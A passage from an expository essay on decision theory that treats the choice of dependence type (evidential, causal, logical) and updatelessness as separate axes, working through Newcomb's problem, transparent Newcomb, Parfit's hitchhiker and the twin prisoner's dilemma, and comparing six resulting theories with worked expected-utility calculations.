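# Type of dependence and updatelessness: two separate disagreements among decision theories

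## What are the two questions on which decision theories differ?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a company, a computer program) should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. Writers usually present the theories that come up most often, causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), as three rivals, which conflates two disagreements. The first is about which kind of dependence between a choice and the state of the world should count when an agent weighs its options. The second is about what information the agent should use to weigh them, such as everything it now knows or only what it believed before its latest observations.

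### Credence, utility and expected utility

An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Utility is the strength of its desire for an outcome, and in the standard puzzles dollars serve as the unit. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it comes about if the agent does A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(S and A)

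The sum runs over a set of states S, exactly one of which obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't study. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Suppose that passing has a utility of 10 for him, that the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and that his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 50% if he does not. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

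The difficulty is how to interpret the word "if". Probability theory offers the conditional probability P(S | A), which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). An agent that conditions on an act A considers only the possibilities in which it does A, and works out what share of their total probability belongs to those in which S is also true. This gives the right answer for the student. But conditional probability measures evidence, and A can be evidence for S without influencing S. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

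### The first question: which kind of dependence?

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the case that made this difference matter, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B. She put the million in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

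| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Conditional on taking one box, the agent should be 99% confident that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it should be only 1% confident, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. (*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing, evidently a slip.) EDT requires the agent to start with nonzero credence in each act. An agent already certain that it will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, because that would mean dividing by zero.

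CDT is the rule to choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed what the act does not cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models are one standard way to make this precise. They consist of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable, which Pearl writes do(X = x), means setting it to a value by hand, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and recomputing only what lies downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, which is why the two correlate. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the predisposition, so the probability that box B is full stays the same, at p, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), or $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by exactly $1,000,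 whatever the value of p.

One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do tend to leave with $1 million. Causal decision theorists mostly accept this but deny that it matters. They argue that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

A second puzzle, the twin prisoner's dilemma, has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT the agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 to her winnings whatever the twin does. Under EDT she cooperates, because her cooperating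 is strong evidence that the twin does too. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this case is Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the predictor, and in this version the agent's possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

There may be more to the twins' case than evidence or causation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, but their results match because both do the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it is also known as logical dependence. It holds between two things that both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not either causes the other. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo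 both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of logical dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator's output both causally and logically.

Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. The twins compute the same function, so an FDT agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function in her head, so she is something like a twin. The FDT agent therefore calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, the same as under EDT.

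Separating evidential from logical dependence takes a different sort of case, such as the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion both gives people a love of smoking and usually gives them cancer. An agent who simply conditions on smoking treats it as evidence of the lesion and abstains. Agents who follow CDT or FDT smoke, because abstaining does not remove the lesion and the lesion is not computing anyone's decision. It is doubtful how well this case separates the two kinds of dependence. Defenders of EDT have long replied that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence, so smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this "tickle defense" yields a version of EDT that smokes, though the same version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising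 Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, remark that philosophers question whether the lesion problem is well defined. The case for separating causal dependence from the other two is much stronger.

Logical dependence has its own difficulty, because it requires supposing things that are logically impossible. If a decision function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returned "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They are encouraged that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This shows that such reasoning is possible, but not that it has correct answers. MacDermott and colleagues raise a related problem about evidence. An agent can learn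 what it needs to know to apply EDT by watching similar agents choose, and what it needs to know to apply CDT by assigning acts to them at random, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observation or experiment would show how the world varies with the output of a function.

### The second question: judged from when?

Even if all of that were settled, decision theorists could still disagree about what an agent should do with a fact once it has learned it. For example, a traveller dying in the desert would gladly have promised a passing driver $1,000 for a lift to the city. She is now in the city and knows it, and the driver has no way to collect the money.

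This problem is called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller means to pay, and being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she should keep her money according to both CDT and EDT, because paying would cause her to lose $1,000 and, given that she has already arrived, would be evidence only of that loss. But if she can foresee that she will keep the money, she cannot honestly say in the desert that she will pay, so the driver leaves without her.

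An agent's prior credences are those it has before an observation, and its posterior credences are those it has after conditioning on what it observed. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each observation the agent might make, such as "pay on reaching the city". Under an updateful theory, the agent judges its options by its posterior credences. Under an updateless theory, it judges whole policies by its prior credences, then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation it actually made. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying has a prior expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A policy of not paying has a prior expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so an updateless agent pays.

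An updateless theory needs both halves of that definition. If the traveller compares policies while conditioning on her arrival, "pay on reaching the city" still costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because choosing a policy by posterior credences would hardly ever differ from choosing an act by them.

The question also arises without a driver who can read minds. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the rationality forum LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Hunting him down would now leave Alice worse off than letting the theft go, so standard game theory counts it as irrational. But if people seldom steal from those who carry out such threats, a policy of carrying them out may well have been better for Alice, because she would rarely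 have to act on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conciliatory position within causal decision theory, on which it is rational, before meeting Newcomb's predictor, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box remains irrational when the time comes. Someone who holds this position still accepts the causal view of dependence. She judges the disposition from the earlier standpoint and the act from the later one. An updateless theorist would judge both from the earlier standpoint.

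### How the questions came to be bundled

For decades the professional literature on Newcomb's problem concentrated on dependence. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to David Lewis that expected utility should use the probability of "if I were to do A, S would obtain" instead of the probability of S given A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one, which Richard Jeffrey had set out in the 1960s.

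The question of standpoint arose separately, in work on plans. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon there seems to be no reason to drink, and anyone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), David Gauthier and Edward McClennen held that a rational agent drinks. They thought that being rational means following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and that this procedure includes sticking resolutely to a plan one did well to adopt. Their argument requires no unusual view of how the world depends on a choice, but many philosophers find its conclusion about the toxin hard to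 believe.

The two lines of thought came together online in 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called counterfactual mugging, about whether to pay up after losing a coin toss, on 19 March, and Wei Dai's proposal followed on 13 August. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. Dai answers the first question by having the algorithm consider what would follow from its returning one output instead of another, including what would follow for any program that runs a different but logically equivalent algorithm. He answers the second by having it do no explicit Bayesian updating, so it must still consider a possible world that its input seems to rule out, unless events there are logically independent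 of its output.

The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came after Dai's post. The first version still picked a single output for the input it received. In 2010 Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees a coin toss and can then ask for $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses separately for each side of the coin may settle on $10. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, selects a whole policy and always gets the $20.

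A theory can differ from CDT on one question without differing on the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which Dai had been trying to anticipate, departed from CDT only on the type of dependence. According to an older revision of the LessWrong entry, a timeless agent does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far, whereas an updateless agent does what it would have committed to without taking its observations into account. But FDT, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2017, again departs from CDT on both questions. By their account, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, where a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, and it does not respond to an observation by conditioning on it.

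Yudkowsky and Soares claim three successes for this package. FDT agents do better than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. A new view of dependence is enough for the first two, because the agent observes nothing before choosing in either, but it is not enough for the third. An agent who believed in logical dependence but conditioned on having reached the city would take the lift as given and keep her $1,000, just as CDT and EDT agents do. The traveller gets out of the desert because she doesn't condition on having reached the city, and followers of CDT and EDT could do the same. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat dependence and updating as separate axes, with three positions on dependence and two on updating, which gives six possible theories.

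## How do the two questions yield six decision theories?

To define the six theories, MacDermott and colleagues draw every decision problem as the same kind of diagram. The theories differ in what the agent does to the diagram when it calculates an expected utility, and in how it draws some of the arrows. The diagrams include a separate variable for the agent's policy, so they can represent the question of standpoint as well as the question of dependence. Other work uses different notation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still describes the field as lacking a unified modelling language, and defines EDT and CDT afresh with structural equations, which give the value of each variable as a function of its causes.

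### Mechanised causal graphs

Newcomb's problem needs three ordinary variables: the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. Arrows run from D and P to U, because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and what is in them. In an ordinary causal graph, the agent's predisposition accounts for the correlation between D and P.

A mechanised causal graph is a more systematic replacement. It gives every ordinary variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which fixes the probability of each of the variable's values given its other causes. The decision's mechanism is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into acts. In a problem with a single decision, that rule is the agent's whole policy, written Π here. The prediction's mechanism is the rule the predictor uses to make a forecast. She forecasts well because she knows what sort of agent she is dealing with, so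 an arrow runs from Π to the prediction's mechanism. Π therefore has two routes to the payoff, one through the decision and the other through the prediction's mechanism and the prediction.

The device comes from game theory. Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2023) use it in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* to show what each player takes into account when picking a strategy, so their added arrows run from other mechanisms into a player's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the important arrow runs the other way, from the agent's rule into the predictor's.

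If the agent conditions on taking one box, the information travels backwards from D to Π, since an agent that takes one box probably has a one-boxing policy, and then forwards to the prediction. If it instead intervenes on D, it removes the arrow from Π to D, so the act is no longer evidence about the policy or the prediction. If it intervenes on Π, it changes everything downstream of Π, including the prediction.

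In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the shape of the graph depends on what it means to change a policy. MacDermott and colleagues describe the twins as agents with identical source code, which a computer compiles, or translates, into a policy for each. Changing the agent's policy could mean changing the result of compiling the code on her machine only. The twin's policy then stays the same, and the source code is a common cause of both policies. Or it could mean changing how the code compiles everywhere. The twin's policy then changes too, and the graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the first graph a causal model and the second a logical-causal model.

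### The six formulas

In the formulas below, E[U | …] is the expected utility given whatever follows the bar, O is what the agent has observed, and do( ) marks an intervention.

- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]. The agent conditions on its act and on its observation.
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o], in a causal model. The agent conditions on its observation but intervenes on its act.
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o], in a logical-causal model. The agent does the same as under CDT, but the effects of its act include logical ones.
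- Updateless EDT: E[U | Π = π]. The agent conditions on having a certain policy and on nothing else.
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(Π = π)], in a causal model. The agent intervenes on its policy and ignores its observation when comparing policies.
- FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)], in a logical-causal model. The agent intervenes on its policy, and the change reaches everything that depends on the policy logically.

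Within each row of the scheme, the causal and functional theories use the same formula and differ only in the graph. Without a qualifier, "EDT" and "CDT" refer to the updateful theories, but "FDT" refers to the updateless one.

Updateful FDT is the least familiar of the six. An agent that intervened on its act in the ordinary way would cut the act off from its policy, and so from its twin, and would defect like a CDT agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between policy and decision, so that choosing an act logically affects the policy. They offer this only as an intuition. When the agent sees the prediction before choosing, the reversed arrow creates a loop in which the prediction influences the decision, the decision influences the policy, the policy influences the predictor's mechanism, and the mechanism influences the prediction. Their definition of a causal graph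 excludes such loops. Intervening on the decision breaks the loop, but the agent's starting graph still contains it.

MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of this theory, though they see a resemblance to Wolfgang Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should take one box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, summarises Spohn as holding that the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, because deliberation only reveals a view it already had. An updateful FDT agent must similarly believe that choosing an act also settles what its policy was all along. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. This is a fair objection for humans, the only participants Neal allows in the standard problem, but it has less force for a computer program, because a predictor could run the program in advance and observe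 any changes of mind.

### The table of verdicts

The third problem in the comparison is transparent Newcomb. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees $1,000 in the first and $1,000,000 in the second. The predictor filled the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
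| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

(In one sentence of their text, MacDermott and colleagues have CDT agents taking one box in transparent Newcomb. This is a slip, since both their argument and their table have them taking two.)

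Each updateful theory has an updateless partner that uses the same kind of dependence, so comparing the two isolates the effect of updating. EDT and updateless EDT differ only in transparent Newcomb, as do the two versions of FDT. CDT and updateless CDT differ in both transparent and ordinary Newcomb. None of the three pairs differs in the twins case.

Comparing theories that take the same position on updating isolates the effect of dependence. Among the three updateful theories, CDT differs from the other two in ordinary Newcomb and the twin case, but all three give the same answer in transparent Newcomb. The updateless theories differ only in the twin case, where updateless CDT agents defect.

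So an agent takes both boxes in ordinary Newcomb only if it is both causal and updateful. If it takes one box, we can't tell from that choice alone whether it rejects causal dependence, updating, or both. Cooperating with a twin shows that an agent is not causal, because causal agents defect whether or not they are updateless. In transparent Newcomb, every updateless agent takes one box and every updateful agent takes both, so the choice shows whether an agent is updateless.

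The six rows contain only four different patterns. EDT matches updateful FDT in every column, and updateless EDT matches FDT, so these problems cannot distinguish evidential from logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues expect EDT and updateful FDT to differ on XOR blackmail, which is not in the table.

### Why updatelessness takes two changes

Each updateless formula replaces the act D in its updateful counterpart with the policy Π and drops the observation O. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act.

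Parfit's hitchhiker gains nothing by comparing policies if she takes her arrival in the city as fixed. If she reasons causally, dropping that observation is not enough either. Her policy affects the driver's prediction, which affects whether she arrives, which affects her decision about paying. If she drops the observation but still intervenes on the decision, she doesn't change the driver's prediction, which comes earlier in the chain, so paying gains her nothing. Her calculation includes her policy's influence on the driver only if she both drops the observation and intervenes on her policy.

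An agent that drops the observation when choosing a rule still uses it when it acts. For example, before hearing any weather forecast, an agent can adopt the rule of carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain. It later uses the forecast to find out what the rule prescribes, but not to judge the rule again. If it had to pick a single act in advance instead of a rule, it would carry an umbrella either every day or never.

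Ordinary Newcomb seems to be an exception to their remark that choosing a policy hardly ever differs from choosing an act if the agent keeps its observation. The agent has no observation to drop there, yet CDT agents take two boxes and updateless CDT agents take one. The difference comes entirely from whether the agent intervenes on its act or on its policy. The act comes after the prediction, but the predictor's mechanism depends on the policy, so setting the policy to one-boxing makes the box likely to be full.

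Their remark is much more likely to hold for evidential theories, which condition on the act. When there is nothing to observe, an act and the policy behind it provide the same evidence. An "updateless" causal theory, however, differs in two ways: it doesn't condition on observations, and it intervenes at an earlier point. The earlier intervention alone can change the verdict.

This also explains why the twins column is the same for an updateful theory and its updateless partner. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness makes no difference in the twin version of any game in normal form, where each player makes a single choice without observing anything first. There is again no observation to drop. Intervening on the policy does not help a causal agent either, because in a causal model its twin's policy is not downstream of its own. An updateful FDT agent already affects its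 twin through its act, by way of the reversed arrow.

### Eight cells, or twelve

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT, classified decision theories differently, using a cube with three axes and eight cells. A theory can be causal or evidential, it can be updateless or updateful, and its agent can think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. Garrabrant thought that FDT was mostly about this last axis, which he believed most decision theorists had not really considered. His remarks appear in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI staff and two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy that Rob Bensinger published in 2021.

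Carlsmith tried to restate the cube as three questions about evaluating some item X. Should the agent use conditional probabilities or something like causation? Is X its algorithm or something else, such as its act? Should it use all its information or only a prior? Abram Demski, also of MIRI, objected to the second question. He said that an agent controls its policy but cannot change its whole algorithm, so it makes little sense for it to compare algorithms.

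Demski also thought that the algorithm axis combined two separate insights. One is that an agent should choose as if it controlled all its instances, every place where its algorithm runs. The other is that it should choose a policy instead of an act. Someone who accepted only the first would probably handle ordinary Newcomb correctly but be confused by the transparent version. He therefore suggested three positions on this axis, where the agent evaluates the act of a single instance, the act of all its instances, or a policy. With two positions on each of the other axes, that makes twelve cells.

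With the finer division, Demski can describe an agent that evaluates policies but still updates on what it observes, and he thought that timeless decision theory was of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues have no cell for such an agent, because they expect it to behave like one that evaluates acts. Carlsmith asked for a case that separates evaluating policies updatefully from being updateless, and Demski named counterfactual mugging. Ordinary Newcomb appears to separate the updateful agent that evaluates policies from the one that evaluates acts, at least when both reason causally. In the same conversation, Demski said that updateful FDT is basically timeless decision theory, so a theory belonging in the updateful FDT cell existed before MacDermott and colleagues described that cell.

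MacDermott and colleagues reduce Garrabrant's eight cells to six by folding the algorithm axis into the question of dependence. They argue that the axis makes no difference for an evidential agent, because evidence about what it decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. The agent reaches the same verdicts whether it thinks of itself as one machine or as an algorithm, so two pairs of cells merge. The axis does matter for a causal agent, because it determines whether an intervention reaches one machine or every place where the computation runs. They treat this as a choice between two notions of causation and list both alongside conditioning as types of dependence.

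Wei Dai's UDT is an awkward case for this argument. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intends it to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, and that it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. If so, thinking of oneself as an algorithm does make a difference to an evidential agent. They respond by treating UDT's notion of dependence as logical-causal, which puts it in the same cell as FDT. Dai might not accept this classification. In the exchange, Bensinger quotes Soares's recollection that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and hopes to get the same kind of reasoning by conditioning on a probability distribution that includes uncertainty about logical facts. Nobody has formally defined either theory, so it is hard to tell whether grouping them together ignores a real difference.

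*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post of July 2026, also arrives at two axes, with the cells arranged in the same way. It treats the choice between EDT and CDT as a matter of counterfactuals and the choice between updateful and updateless as a matter of commitment, and holds that only the first belongs to decision theory. On this view, the second is about how an agent should bind its later self, even to acts that will be irrational by then.

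### Doubts about the algorithmic picture

Demski remarked in 2021 that almost everyone who had thought hard about it agreed that an agent controls the policy of those who sufficiently resemble it. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, finds this confidence puzzling. Like many people, he feels that he ought to cooperate with an exact copy of himself. But he points out that this feeling is not an argument for thinking of oneself as an algorithm, because someone who thinks of herself as a physical object and follows EDT will also cooperate.

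Dai favors the algorithmic picture mainly because it seems to allow a precise definition of a decision. If an AI knows its own source code S, the consequences of its doing X could be defined as whatever follows logically from the statement that S outputs X. No agent, however intelligent, could know every detail of itself as a physical system, so Dai sees no equally precise definition on the physical picture. He concedes that humans do not know their own source code and that he does not know how to apply the idea to them.

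DiGiovanni answers that "decision" may be a vague concept. An agent can still ask what to expect if its brain goes through the process it calls deciding to do X, given everything else it knows. He also thinks it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions people use to represent physical processes with inputs and outputs than that they are basic constituents of the world. Some defenders of the algorithmic picture reply that it is just more general, with the physical picture as a special case. But DiGiovanni notes that they draw substantive conclusions from it, such as that one should take one box in transparent Newcomb. Such a conclusion requires an agent to identify with its algorithm over and above the particular object running it, and the picture's greater generality is no reason to do so.

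If he is right, there is much less reason to hold the theories in the functional column. The question of whether to update still applies, because a physical agent can ask which policy would have been best before it observed anything.

### What each theory requires the agent to know

The theories also differ in the information they need as input. *What is a decision theory as a mathematical object*, a question posted online, observes that EDT takes a probability distribution, CDT a causal model and FDT a logical model, so it is not obvious that one mathematical definition could cover all three. MacDermott and colleagues make the comparison with Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Its three rungs, from lowest to highest, concern which things are associated, what an intervention would bring about, and what would have happened had things gone differently.

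EDT needs only the lowest rung, which an agent can reach by watching others like it. The agent's knowledge of itself may matter too. Demski argued in the 2021 exchange that an EDT agent will learn to take one box if the predictor knows the agent's act better than the agent does. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, Demski argued, the agent will learn to take two boxes, because its self-knowledge makes the act uninformative about the prediction. The "one box" in the EDT row therefore assumes that the predictor can foresee the agent's choice better than the agent can.

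CDT needs the second rung, so it needs an experiment that assigns acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues add that the assignment must come from outside the system. If Newcomb's predictor could foresee it, agents assigned to take one box would usually find box B full, and the experimenter would mistake the predictor's foresight for an effect of the act. If the predictor cannot foresee it, box B is full equally often in both groups, and agents assigned to take both boxes leave with $1,000 more on average.

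For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns policies instead of acts. If she installs them before the predictor examines the agents, the predictions depend on the installed policies, and agents assigned one-boxing average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for the rest. The two experiments favor opposite choices but are consistent, because the first measures the effect of an act after the prediction and the second measures the effect of a policy installed before it.

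Both versions of FDT need the results of interventions on logical variables, and the case of the twins shows why it is hard to devise an experiment that reveals them. Reprogramming one twin does not change the other. Reprogramming both amounts to two ordinary interventions, and the experimenter would do this only if she had already concluded that both twins run the same function, which is what an FDT agent needs to discover.

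Researchers at MIRI knew of the difficulty before FDT was named. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wrote that it was not yet clear how to encode logical relations in a graph, or how a change at one node should spread to the others. They added that finding all the exact copies of an agent's algorithm might not be enough, since other agents may act on imperfect models of it. The problem was still open in July 2026, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. The commenter argues that even a way to reason about logically impossible suppositions would give us only "Self-FDT", whose followers cooperate reliably with exact copies of their source code and with nobody else. Extending it would require saying when two different algorithms are similar enough.

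Beckstead raised this question in 2021 by asking how many votes besides her own a voter in a presidential election should think of herself as casting. Demski answered in evidential terms that the voter should ask how strongly her decision correlates with those of other voters, and how much stronger the correlation would be if she set aside some of what she knows.

MacDermott and colleagues similarly conclude, for the whole functional column, that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They argue that it requires only information about correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems as doubtful as the smoking lesion. Their table supports this for the cases it covers, but they may understate how much information an updateless EDT agent needs. A policy includes responses to observations that an agent never makes, so watching what the agent does on one occasion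 does not reveal its policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a worked example of evidential dependence between agents that doesn't use a logical graph. The agents play a repeated game, and each is uncertain which of many possible universes it inhabits. Within any one universe, the agents choose independently given the history of play. But an agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what the others are doing at that moment. Because the agents update on the history of play, they are closer to EDT than to its updateless version.

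Reservations about the substitute concern agents that reason imperfectly. Demski said in 2021 that EDT fails in Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that must judge whether its own reasoning is sound, and that variants of FDT often succeed there. Garrabrant was inclined to think that an updateless, algorithmic version of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner. He also thought that pretending to be an ideal reasoner can be catastrophic, and that causal theories, though uglier, come closer to the right answer when an agent's beliefs about itself are flawed.

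## Why does transparent Newcomb depend on updating?

Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised the transparent problem as a reply to one-boxers who ask why two-boxers aren't rich. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes their original version, in which the subject takes the opaque box, learns what is in it, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. EDT and CDT agents both take the $1,000, so if the predictor is good, both usually end up with little else. If getting rich were the test of a decision theory, EDT would fail it along with CDT.

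The version in the table of verdicts comes from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. In this version, the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to seeing box B full. Below, "99% accurate" means that this forecast is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy.

### Once the agent has seen the money

Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Under both CDT and EDT, she conditions on this. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she sees that box B is empty, she compares $0 with $1,000 and again takes both.

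CDT recommends taking both boxes in both ordinary and transparent Newcomb, but EDT recommends it only in the transparent version. There, an EDT agent already knows what is in box B, so her act can't be evidence about it. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, conditioning on the prediction blocks the path that runs back from the decision through the policy and the predictor, leaving only the direct arrow from the decision to the payoff. Taking both full boxes would still be evidence that the predictor had misjudged her, but that doesn't affect how much money she gets.

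This argument works only if the predictor can make mistakes. If the predictor were infallible, there would be zero probability that the box is full and the agent takes both, so an EDT agent who sees a full box could not condition on taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT agents ignore acts of probability zero, so this agent's only option would be to one-box. To avoid this complication, Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* stipulates that the predictor could be wrong next time.

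Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, since she takes one box when she can't see the money and two when she can. The blindfold helps if the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it, because she is then back in ordinary Newcomb and can expect $990,000. If the predictor instead forecasts how she would respond to seeing a full box, the blindfold is useless, because she would take both boxes if she saw it.

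Greene mentions a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that makes EDT's pair of verdicts look odd even when no blindfold is for sale. According to this principle, if someone can work out that she would think an option best whatever she learned, she should choose it now. The EDT agent in ordinary Newcomb knows that she would want both boxes whether she saw box B full or empty, yet she takes one. CDT agents follow the principle, since they take both boxes in each problem. Evidential decision theorists can reply that the principle begs the question, because the agent's act is still evidence about the contents while she can't see them.

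### Policies compared before she looks

An updateless agent compares policies before taking account of what she sees. She has four policies to compare, since she can take one box or both if she sees that the large box is full, and one box or both if she sees that it is empty.

| Policy | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both | empty, $1,000 | full, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
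| Always take one | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $0 | $990,000 |
| Take one only if box B is full | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take one only if box B is empty | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

For the first policy, the sum is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues also get $11,000, but the calculation in their footnote uses $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 for the lucky two-boxer, which would make the total $10,990.

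The best policy is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. Its expected payoff is $10 higher than that of always taking one box, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does when box B is empty, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Her response to a full box matters far more. If she takes both boxes when box B is empty, switching from two boxes to one when it is full raises her expected payoff by $979,010.

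The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability p, the best policy yields p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and always taking both yields p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. The first is larger whenever p is above about 50.03%. So an updateless agent will turn down the extra $1,000 even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, while an updateful EDT agent will take it unless the predictor is perfect.

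Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result for FDT by evaluating the response to a full box on its own. They write q for the agent's credence that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. Returning "one box" for a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and returning "both" is worth $10,010 + $990q. (The paper prints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is worth more for every q from 0 to 1, so the agent can choose this response without first choosing her response to an empty box. Strangely, she does this calculation while looking at a full box, yet when she imagines taking both, she imagines that box B is probably empty.

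### Why causal dependence is enough

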